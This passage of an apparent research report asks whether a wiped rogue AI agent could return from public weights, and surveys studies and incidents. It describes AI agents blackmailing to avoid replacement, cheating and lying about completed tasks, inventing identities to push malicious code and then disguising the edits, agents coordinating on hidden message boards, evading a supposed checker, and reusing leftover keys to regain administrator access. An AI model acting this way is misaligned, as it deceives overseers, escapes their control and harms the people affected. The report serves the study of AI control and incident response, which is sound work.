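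A trigger can look unlike the behaviour it sets off. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all in a distinctive format. When the researchers later asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Inoculation prompting reduced this to nearly zero in most runs when the model had no other instructions. But the model then gave the name almost every time it received the inoculation prompt, and in some runs the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", had the same effect.

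Triggers make it harder to tell whether a harmful tendency was in the weights or in the records. Pedlar's dishonesty might have required both a disposition in the weights and a trigger in its files, perhaps the layout of its invoice template. The raid would then have destroyed the trigger but not the disposition. A new agent running on the same weights might work honestly for months, then become dishonest when a client's message happened to resemble the lost template. Investigators who tested the public weights with standard questions would probably find nothing wrong. They would be more likely to find the disposition if they had kept Pedlar's logs and tested the model in the contexts where Pedlar had misbehaved.

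### Situations that bring out harm

An agent's situation can also give it a motive to cause harm. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic's main finding was that models from every company did harmful things in at least some cases when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

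Nobody had trained these models to blackmail engineers. The scenario gave them a motive, and the willingness to act on it was already in the weights. A new agent with an easy job and no prospect of being replaced might never behave this way. But Pedlar's situation was close to the scenario, because it had to earn money or be switched off. Starting another self-supporting agent on the same weights would recreate that motive, even without Pedlar's notes. That agent's instructions could also make a difference, because models readily accept a prompt's description of what counts as the self, and so perhaps its description of what would threaten that self.

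One objection is that the scenarios were artificial. They were fictional and left the model few options besides harm or failure. *SchemeArena* (2026) is more systematic because it varies the conditions separately, but its tools are also simulated, with GPT-4o making up the result of every tool call. A model might behave differently if it were dealing with a real engineer.

The published scenarios have also lost much of their value as tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of them on newer models. Every model clearly refused to leak a company's files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, the models mostly refused or seemed to be heading towards a refusal when a length limit cut off their answers. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios, since developers may have trained their models to handle the published ones.

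*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this behaviour after finding it in Claude 4. Anthropic's companion article of the same name reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented dilemmas similar to the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic got the same improvement on the test from a different dataset of difficult requests for advice, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

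According to The Jerusalem Post, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original test, though Anthropic still regards the problem as unsolved. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

The willingness to blackmail was therefore partly a property of particular checkpoints, and later training reduced it. But an open-weight checkpoint from 2025 keeps its dispositions for as long as anyone has a copy, even if the publisher improves later models.

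Ordinary work can also bring out bad behaviour. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, studied agents inside four large AI companies in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at one programming task when METR made it hard enough. The companies themselves reported much lower rates for less difficult work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for its predecessor.

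In one METR test, Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular older model, but the account provided for it had no credit left. Opus 4.6 noted that the scoring covered only the results, searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. It had no instruction to break the rules. An agent in Pedlar's position would run into obstacles like this every week.

### What a rate means over many runs

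These experiments all measure how often a model shows a disposition. Even if a model has a harmful tendency, most agents started from its weights may behave well. AISI's July 2026 tests are a useful example because the agents' actions affected real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models 122 times on a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against cyberattacks.

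In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone. AISI believes they took these actions to complete the exercise, so the aim came from the task.

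Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2 per cent. If each run has probability p of producing such an act, and the runs are independent, the chance that a single run goes well is 1 − p. The chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one bad run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20 strangers each started an agent under the same conditions (p = 10/122, n = 20), the chance of trouble from at least one agent would be about 82 per cent. Any one stranger would probably see nothing wrong.

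That figure combines models that behaved very differently. Of the 19 separate actions AISI counted, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs were of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Chance of at least one in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 44% |
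| Five other models | 44 | 0 | None observed | No direct estimate |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 82% |

Surviving weights belong to one model, so the last row doesn't describe any agent that anyone could restart. If someone picked a model at random, in the proportions AISI tested, and ran it 20 times, the observed rates imply about a 48 per cent chance of at least one bad run, because a third of the time they would have picked one of the five models with no bad runs. Those five models' results don't prove that they are safe. Even if they all had a true rate as high as 6.6 per cent, they would have no bad runs in 44 about one time in twenty. At that rate, 20 runs would have a 74 per cent chance of including at least one bad run.

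The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the exercise, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules. A few early events may have caused several of the 9 bad runs out of 43, so that count is weaker evidence about the weights than it looks. The faulty prompt doesn't explain all of the behavior, though, because some agents did the same things with all the instructions they needed.

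The agents' shared accounts and files, which were stored outside any weights, also persisted between runs. If investigators wipe an agent but leave such material on a public website, a new agent that finds it may be more likely to misbehave than the model alone.

AISI warns against applying its figures to ordinary use, where the companies' filters would be on. This is less reassuring for open weights, because someone who runs a model on their own machine has no such filter unless they install one. But AISI had given the agents a task that involved attacking computer systems, and a fresh agent with a translation business would have far less occasion to do anything similar.

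An agent that commits an unsanctioned act is also still far from being a lasting rogue agent. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no attempt by the agents to escape their test environment and no resulting real-world harm. To become another Pedlar, a fresh agent would have to keep misbehaving for months while paying its bills and staying unnoticed, and the rates don't measure how often that would happen.

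### What a holder can change

So far the stranger has run the public weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can also train them further, which can strengthen the old disposition, remove it, or replace it with another.

Removing a publisher's safeguards takes little training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that further training on harmful examples has consistently undone them within dozens of steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the most resistant methods of making a model forget harmful knowledge withstand several hundred steps. Both figures are tiny compared with the number of steps used to train the model in the first place.

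Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better. In one experiment cited in the Singapore document, a model trained without text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning about them later as models treated with methods applied after training. But this filtering limits what a model knows and does not protect against harmful dispositions. A publisher can leave out papers on pathogens, but lying and cheating appear throughout human writing, and a model needs to understand them to follow a novel or spot a fraud.

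Retraining can also make a harmful model safer, though the holder may struggle to tell whether it has worked. In Dubiński and colleagues' study, training on 10,000 good conversations removed nearly all the misalignment that their standard questions could detect, but the code format still brought out misalignment. A careful person who wanted to run Pedlar's model honestly could do the same and still miss a trigger. They could even make the model worse, since training on popular chemistry answers caused some misalignment in Zhang and colleagues' models.

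Training a model to take on a new character does not always work. The training that made GPT-4o prefer the "awakened" persona barely changed Llama's preferences. Someone trying to recreate Pedlar might therefore end up with a dishonest model that behaves quite differently from the original.

If a holder deliberately trains a model to defraud people, the danger comes from that person and their training data. They could do it with any capable open model, even one Pedlar never ran on, so destroying Pedlar's records more thoroughly would not have stopped them. If the hash of the new agent's weights differs from the published one, Pedlar's history may have little to do with how the agent behaves. If the hashes match and there is no adapter, investigators would still have to find out whether the harm came from the agent's instructions or from a disposition that every copy of the model shares.

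## What happened when deployed agents and personas lost a part

Companies often withdraw models, close services and wipe servers that people or agents are still using. Some of these events have separated weights from the records and characters that depended on them, as the raid on Pedlar would. These cases involve more accumulated history than most laboratory tests, but usually nobody measured the agent's behavior beforehand. None involved a rogue agent that defenders had eradicated.

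### The GPT-4o personas

In 2025 some ChatGPT users began talking to what they believed was an awakened AI. GPT-4o was playing a character that talked a lot about recursion and becoming, and that persuaded users to share the prompts that produced it. Anyone who pasted such a prompt into their own chat could get a similar character. Kulveit regards this as a form of self-replication, in which a persona spreads by getting people to run particular text on the same weights.

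The prompts for these personas were public and are still available, but OpenAI controlled the weights. According to Kulveit, the company first trained its models not to support the personas, then sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o. The company announced the second removal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February.

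OpenAI's August reversal restored the personas' missing part almost at once. Users still had their prompts and conversations, and OpenAI still had the weights, so the company only had to decide to reconnect them. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the personas before and after the gap.

By early 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of how many people cared about a GPT-4o persona, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers and most users could not have chosen it. Even 0.1 per cent is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

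Pasting old conversations into other models generally failed to bring the companions back, but Kulveit gives no count of attempts or successes. He thinks some personas may move more easily than others. Users' verdicts would be hard to interpret, because a user might reject a close copy over a small difference out of grief, or accept a poor one out of desperation to have the companion back.

The failures also have more than one possible cause. A model with different weights would probably have played the character differently, but OpenAI had also trained its newer models to resist the persona. A failed move to one of those models is therefore weak evidence of how well the persona would have done on a model not trained against it.

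Some people could still use GPT-4o's weights after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the retired models would remain in the API, the service through which software developers use OpenAI's models. Someone with a prompt, a saved conversation and a developer account could have continued a persona there, at least for a while, though perhaps not on the same checkpoint. Context Studios' *Farewell, GPT-4o*, a software vendor's blog post, gives 17 February as the closing date for an API version called chatgpt-4o-latest and says that other GPT-4o versions would stay. A persona that depended on how one version behaved might have changed on another GPT-4o version.

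Kulveit thinks the suppression worked because three conditions held:

- OpenAI had full control of the weights and the hardware they ran on.
- It was willing to train its models specifically against these personas.
- Other developers did not offer the personas a refuge, or also trained against them.

He argues that suppression might have failed without any one of these. With Pedlar, defenders would lack the first from the start, and training the publisher's next model to refuse Pedlar's kind of work would not make up for it. A company that rents out processors might also run the model without knowing anything about Pedlar. But defenders would have one advantage over OpenAI, because investigators had erased the only copies of Pedlar's instructions and notes, while the awakened personas' prompts were all over the internet.

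### Replika and Soulmate in 2023

Users of companion apps had faced similar losses. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, blocked the companions from erotic role-play. The companions kept their names and appearance. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), found that the change led users to feel their companion's identity had been lost. Those who felt this more strongly mourned more and valued the new version less. The company later let long-standing users switch back to the earlier version.

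The makers of another companion app, Soulmate, shut it down in September 2023. Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users for *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024). Their reactions ranged from indifference to deep grief, and some tried to recreate their companions on another platform.

These studies are good evidence about attachment, but they don't measure what a defender needs to know. Replika's users could feel they had lost a companion when one kind of behaviour stopped and most of the rest remained. Similarly, a former client might take a restarted Pedlar for a new agent because its tone had changed, even if it still had the list of people who never check their invoices. Investigators could not learn from the client's impression whether the restarted agent had Pedlar's plans, passwords or readiness to deceive.

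### Anthropic's preserved weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic has promised to keep models' weights for at least as long as the company exists, even after it stops offering the models. The promise covers every model it has released publicly and those it deploys for significant internal use after the announcement, which Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* dates to 4 November 2025.

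Anthropic gave several reasons for regretting having to retire models, including the loss to users and researchers and uncertainty about the models' welfare. It also promised to write a report on each model it retires and to interview the model about its development and use. It first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6.

When Anthropic retires a model, it normally keeps the weights but ends public access, according to The Decoder. Storing the files is cheap, but Haggstrom quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in line with the number of models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic tells developers to switch to a recommended replacement, although it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

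Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but made an exception to its usual practice by keeping it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Anthropic also planned to publish weekly essays by Opus 3 for at least three months in a newsletter called *Claude's Corner*.

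The essays show that a character produced by training can outlast a model's ordinary service. Anyone who liked Opus 3's default manner can find it again, because it is stored in the weights. That does not apply to an agent someone built on Opus 3 and ran for a year. The commitment covers Anthropic's weights and its reports on them, but not the instructions, memory files or accounts that customers created.

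Even if the agent's owner kept all those files, the model would normally leave service eventually. The owner would then have to connect the files to a newer Claude or another company's model, and the agent's manner would change in the ways GPT-4o's users noticed. If Anthropic later brought the old model back, the owner could reconnect the saved files to it. We can't judge from Opus 3's retirement how well that would work, because Anthropic never withdrew the model from subscribers.

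### Notes that outlived the agents

The best natural evidence about shared memory comes from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a cybersecurity task. But they could all reach one internal store of software packages, and some began leaving messages there.

Agents had started leaving each other messages during training. OpenAI reports that on 12 May an agent could not find a file it needed and left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were also using the package store as a message board. On 26 June, agents in a later set of tests gained administrator access to the store, and they continued to exchange messages there until heavy traffic took it offline on 4 July.

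METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the events that followed, mainly from 7 to 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of 1,196 transcripts that matched a search for the main board, 1,074 came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

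Over the month, the agents lost several parts, some because OpenAI removed them and some through faults or shutdowns that METR could not explain.

| Date in July | What the agents lost | What survived | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | The old board and its messages, and a shared password | The weights, the kind of task and a rebuilt package store | Agents set up new boards on 8 July |
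| 12 | Many running agents, including the main coordinators | The board, the weights and some other agents | Activity fell sharply, but some agents carried on |
| After 13 | Most of the first group of agents | The board | A later group found it and copied some of its practices |
| 19 | Nothing new, but the agents ran on a different model | Keys and code that earlier agents had left | The new agents regained administrator access |
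| 20–29 | The boards, the accounts agents had created, and use of the model | Locked copies of the weights | Nobody could run the main model |

### The board that came back

In the wipe on 6 July, as in the raid on Pedlar, the records disappeared but the weights stayed in use. OpenAI told METR that switching to a fresh copy of the package store had erased every message. The first agents in METR's collection started at about 21:00 on 7 July. OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt store to 16:01 on 8 July, about 19 hours later.

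OpenAI had removed the shared password and restricted what agents could do in the store, so the new agents had to work out another way to communicate, and they put messages in folder names instead of files. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board later that day, without knowing that another group was already using a different one. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

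OpenAI's explanation suggests that the cause was in the weights. The research model had trained while the earlier board existed, and its training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. Erasing the messages would not have undone that training. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

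The agents' situation may have mattered just as much. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An agent stuck on a task it could not solve had a strong reason to look for help, and the package store was one of the few things it could reach. OpenAI also found that the longer agents could work, the more likely they were to join the board. Nobody gave the same tasks and tools to a version of the model trained without a message board, so it is unknown how much of the behaviour came from the training.

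The agents reinvented smaller habits too. One created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, which METR believes had not copied the idea, made its own because the main list had grown too long, and that version spread. METR also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense alone. METR suggests that agents doing similar work on the same or similar models may have shared much of the context without writing it down.

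The new agents reinvented earlier agents' habits, but this did not recover what those agents had learned, and the new agents apparently had to build up shared findings again after the wipe. This assumes the wipe was complete. METR had only OpenAI's statement that it was, and saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

### A successor with its predecessor's notes

The clearest handover took place on 9 July, about ten hours after the main board began. An agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 introduced itself and asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. METR calls this agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI asked METR to leave out part of the name. Because PHASEONE[big] had a much larger budget and could work longer before the test ended, PHASEONE10841 decided to pass on its research and posted a compressed file of its findings in pieces.

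PHASEONE[big] read the notes and skipped an inspection that its predecessor had already done. It later organised hundreds of other agents, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

This is close to a continuation, since one agent took up another's project from written notes. But the older agent was still running, and PHASEONE[big] chose a name to distinguish the two. The notes gave PHASEONE[big] a head start on a task it already had, and it could use them without being the same agent.

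PHASEONE[big] also inherited a mistake from its predecessor, PHASEONE10841. The agents had found a way to calculate the answer to any task, but they believed that a checker would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. PHASEONE10841 warned its successor about the checker, and PHASEONE[big] put much of its effort into getting around it. METR understands that OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated answers. Restored notes can mislead a new agent if they were wrong when written or have since become outdated.

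### What later agents picked up

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process killed them. All 11 agents that METR had identified as the main coordinators of the break-in had stopped by early that day, and activity on the board dropped. The surviving messages and weights did not immediately replace the lost coordinators. But the agents were also running out of useful things to find, so the loss cannot explain the whole drop.

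The remaining agents kept developing the board. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Each published a key for checking its signatures and kept a matching private key for making them. METR counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents that day.

A later group of agents rediscovered the board and sent many more signed messages. This is direct evidence that a practice can pass through surviving notes to agents that were not there when it began. New agents could copy the method from the board, but they could not sign as an earlier agent without its private key. METR mentions the later group only briefly, because its agreement with OpenAI covered events up to 13 July.

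OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. This model came from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, but had its own later training. The new agents recovered part of the old agents' position without using their weights. This is the best evidence in the incident that investigators should look for leftover credentials even when the original model is no longer running.

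OpenAI then removed much more than it had on 6 July. Early on 20 July, its staff disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They later cut the research systems off from the package store. By 23 July, the company had reported shutting down every job that used the research model's family and locking the weights. Six days later, on 29 July, it found another checkpoint from that family still in use, even though it owned every copy and knew what to look for.

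OpenAI told METR that it had encrypted the main model and that its own researchers could no longer use it. Outsiders therefore can't test whether a new agent running on those weights, with an empty message board, would start another.

OpenAI tested the model with the instructions and harness of its commercial products. In these preliminary experiments on the same benchmark, the model's tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. This suggests the same weights can be far less dangerous in another setting. However, OpenAI had an interest in showing that its products were safer than its tests suggested, and the result concerns only one kind of misconduct on one benchmark.

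METR's findings call for some caution, because its researchers had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the reading, and it made errors that they did not catch for some time. The dates of the wipes and shutdowns come from OpenAI's records, but what individual agents thought and why they acted is less certain.

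### Resets, restarts and a lost mailbox

Published cases of an always-on agent restored from a backup, or restarted with no memory, are hard to find. Paul's scaffold dropped his persona, but he never lost his files. The closest examples come from the same OpenAI tests, where faults sometimes returned an agent's machine to an earlier state. This also reverted the agent's memory, but not its posts on the message board. Once the agents noticed this, some began backing up their notes on the board.

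An agent reset to its state from several hours earlier could then read messages it had written since that point but no longer remembered. The same would happen if someone restarted Pedlar from the March backup and gave it access to a mailbox containing letters from April. METR does not measure how much work the reset agents recovered this way, so the case shows how such a recovery could happen but not how well it works.

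Some losses were permanent. An agent known as 53927 volunteered to try to cause a reset, announced its method and then stopped responding. After about ten minutes, the other agents declared the loss permanent and warned one another not to repeat the experiment. Other agents on the same model continued to run, but 53927's transcript ended there.

Agents can also lose access to an account while keeping everything else. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 during which 20 researchers tried to make the Bau Lab agents misbehave. One researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting the whole account on its machine. After she approved this twice, Ash did the reset and lost access to its mail. It still had its weights, its instructions and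 its other memory files, but none of these let it back into the mailbox.

The reset may not have deleted the secret either. Shapira and colleagues point out that nobody had properly verified the deletion, and a reset on Ash's own machine would not erase messages from the mail company's servers. Ash had lost its access, but someone else might still have been able to read the information.

An agent may need people's help to get such an account back. The Bau Lab agents needed a lot of human help to open their email accounts. They also rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work unprompted, and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. A stranger who started one of these agents' models without the agent's files might first have to tell it what to do. OpenAI's agents in July were far more persistent, so this may not hold for newer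 models.

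## What botnet takedowns and rogue-AI response plans show

Police takedowns of botnets provide a longer record of what returns after a wipe. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals infect with malicious software (malware) and control remotely. Like Pedlar, a botnet depends on code, machines, records, passwords and income, and a police operation rarely destroys all of them.

### Emotet's ten-month absence

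Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details. Its operators later turned it into a delivery service, selling other criminals access to infected computers so they could install their own malware. Check Point's *Malware Spotlight* reports that Emotet infected more than 1.5 million computers and caused about $2.5 billion in damage, though these figures are a security vendor's estimates.

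In January 2021 police from several countries took control of the hundreds of servers around the world that ran the Emotet botnet. According to NetSec.news' *Europol Announces Takedown of the Emotet Botnet*, police had to take the servers down at the same time to make it harder for the gang to rebuild. NTT reports that Dutch police said they had also seized databases of passwords that Emotet had stolen. Police arrested two people who they believed had key roles in maintaining the servers. On 25 April an operation led by German authorities removed the malware from infected machines, according to NetSec.news.

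Emotet returned in mid-November 2021. Researchers quoted in The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) described a new version with new control servers. The gang was not yet sending spam and relied on a separate botnet, TrickBot, for its first foothold. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues saw TrickBot-infected machines installing Emotet for the first time since the takedown. TrickBot had survived an attempt to disrupt it in October 2020.

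The arrests had evidently missed people who could produce a new version of Emotet. Those people brought back its capability and project, but not most of its position. The gang had lost its servers and infected machines, so it used somebody else's. Some of those machines may once have been Emotet's own, since Sophos noted in 2019 that computers with Emotet routinely picked up other malware, including TrickBot.

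An analyst at the security company Digital Shadows told SiliconANGLE (2021) that Emotet's return was predictable, because takedowns often halt an operation for a while but don't usually end it. The takedown still kept Emotet out of action for about ten months, giving its victims that time to change their passwords.

### When only the code survives

Emotet's operators kept their code private. The code for two other malware families got out of their authors' control, which makes those families more like an agent whose weights are public.

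The source code of Zeus, a program for stealing banking passwords, leaked in 2011. Other criminals built on it and sold their versions under new names, such as Citadel and Ice IX. Mirai infected cameras, routers and other household devices by trying factory-set passwords, and its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. One of its creators posted the code on a forum in September 2016. He and two others pleaded guilty in a US court in December 2017, but by then other people were running their own variants.

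| Case | What was lost | What survived | What came back | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | Control servers, infections and two suspected members | Other members and their tie to TrickBot | A new version with new servers | Apparently the same gang |
| Zeus, from 2011 | The author's control of the code | Public source code | Related programs with new names | Other criminals |
| Mirai, from 2016 | Its creators, who pleaded guilty | Public source code and devices with factory passwords | Many variants | Other people |
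| Pedlar | Every server, note and key | Public weights | Fresh agents, if anyone starts them | Anyone with the hardware |

The leak of the Zeus code gave new people its capabilities but not the author's victims, money or contacts, so they had to acquire their own. A stranger who downloads Pedlar's model is in much the same situation.

Mirai also shows why stopping a process may achieve little. It ran only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off and on removed it. But if the owner kept the factory password, another infected machine could soon find the device and infect it again. Similarly, if Pedlar's processes were killed but its passwords weren't cancelled, anyone who had copied the passwords could still use them.

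### Where the comparison fails

After a takedown, someone has to rebuild the malware. When the Zeus source code leaked, it was useless until somebody with the right skills adapted it, rented servers and found victims. A model's weights supply much of that skill. Anyone with the weights could ask the model to write the missing software, and might need to know little about programming. Public weights therefore provide more of what a rebuild requires than leaked source code does.

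Surviving copies of Pedlar's weights are still much less help in restoring it than Emotet's surviving gang was in restoring the botnet. The gang members remembered what they had built, wanted it back and knew whom to ask for help. Pedlar's weights contain no record of its business and no goal of restoring it. A new agent started from the weights may be able to defraud the same clients, but someone would first have to give it a reason to look for them.

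A returning agent is also harder to recognise than a returning botnet. Ladutska and colleagues could identify Emotet because its code was distinctive and had no legitimate use. Thousands of people run Pedlar's model for ordinary work, so finding the weights on a server would be no evidence that Pedlar had returned.

We also can't use these cases to estimate how often a destroyed agent would return. Emotet, Zeus and Mirai are famous partly because they lasted, and a botnet that stayed down would attract less attention.

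### Containing an agent and neutralising it

Most plans for rogue AI deal with systems far more dangerous than Pedlar. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It divides the response into containment, which stops the incident from growing, and threat neutralisation, which removes the cause.

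Containment denies an AI the data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots it needs to operate. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, for example by cutting off parts of a network. Class 2 shuts down infrastructure on a large scale, harming perhaps billions of people, and he would reserve it for the most extreme cases. Pedlar resembles what he calls a "nuisance rogue", a system that could do significant harm but lacks the ability or access to seriously resist containment, so Class 0 measures should be enough to stop it.

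He also distinguishes accidents from adversaries. If several AI systems have triggered one another, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash, breaking the connection between them may end the problem. An automatic circuit breaker, like those that halt stock trading, would suit this case. An adversary can adapt, so responders should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

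Gruetzemacher thinks a contained AI can survive in a dormant state and will probably start again once containment measures are relaxed. Lifting containment too early "essentially resets the clock". The history of the Emotet botnet fits the general pattern, because police removed its machines but not the people behind it.

Gruetzemacher's main example of a dormant copy needs more than weights. The AI must also have saved a prompt before its containment and have working credentials for the machines it would use. In this report's terms, the copy is a continuation, restarted from durable state and part of the old position. Gruetzemacher says it would return with knowledge gained from its failed attempt. Weights saved before the attempt could not contain that knowledge, so the model would have to get it from stored text or new information. If responders found the prompt and cancelled the credentials,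 the copy could not start as planned.

Pedlar's public weights differ because they will not start running on their own after investigators finish. Someone has to choose to run them, and that person will have none of Pedlar's preparations.

The framework also needs some adjustment for open models. For an agent on a public model, neutralisation can only sensibly mean removing the state, credentials and hardware that would let that agent resume. If it meant destroying every copy of the weights, responders could never finish, and containment could never end. Gruetzemacher mentions one nearly certain way to remove a threat, which is to keep the infrastructure disconnected or replace it, but he thinks governments would be unlikely to do this unless the damage already approached an existential scale.

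### RAND's options for a global emergency

RAND, an American research organisation, has published several papers on similar emergencies. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. The options he considers are nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools built to fight the rogue system.

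An explosion above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each one would deliver a strong pulse to about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would therefore take about 150 explosions:

(0.10 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150

Buildings would shield many machines, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Vermeer adds that the AI might restore its capability from backed-up systems, in which case people would have crippled their own infrastructure for little benefit.

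Shutting down the internet would cause less destruction but would also leave copies intact. One method would be to disable the central directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use stored addresses instead. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown might contain the AI or slow its spread, but that responders would have to eradicate it by other means, without the internet to coordinate their work.

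Only one of Vermeer's options, a "hunter/killer" AI that would enter infected systems and remove the rogue one, aims directly at eradication. He calls such tools highly speculative and doubts that one could be strong enough to win while staying under human control. Open weights would add another difficulty, because deleting every copy of Pedlar's model would destroy the property of thousands of people who had nothing to do with Pedlar. If the hunter searched for Pedlar's notes instead, it would need information about what they contained.

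Vermeer does not separate weights from durable state. "Backed-up systems" could mean a model, a full set of memories or a control program for robots, and each would restore something different. The distinction may matter little for an AI so capable that a fresh copy could soon do comparable harm, but it matters a great deal for Pedlar, whose advantage over other agents on the same model came from its client list and accounts.

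Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on early detection in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They also advise governments to strengthen the protection of model weights, which is useful for closed models but too late for weights that are already public. They point out that open models also make detection harder, because people can run and modify them with little oversight.

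*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants advised the US president on a simulated worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as widely as the scenario specified. That result partly follows from the scenario and is weak evidence about an agent on a few rented servers. Participants also wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible, so a false claim about who was behind an attack of any size could itself do damage.

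### METR's changing estimate

Vermeer cites METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) as a source for the scenario that would motivate an internet shutdown, in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies. Because the surviving copies are running and can help one another, they are far harder to deal with than weights stored on someone else's disk.

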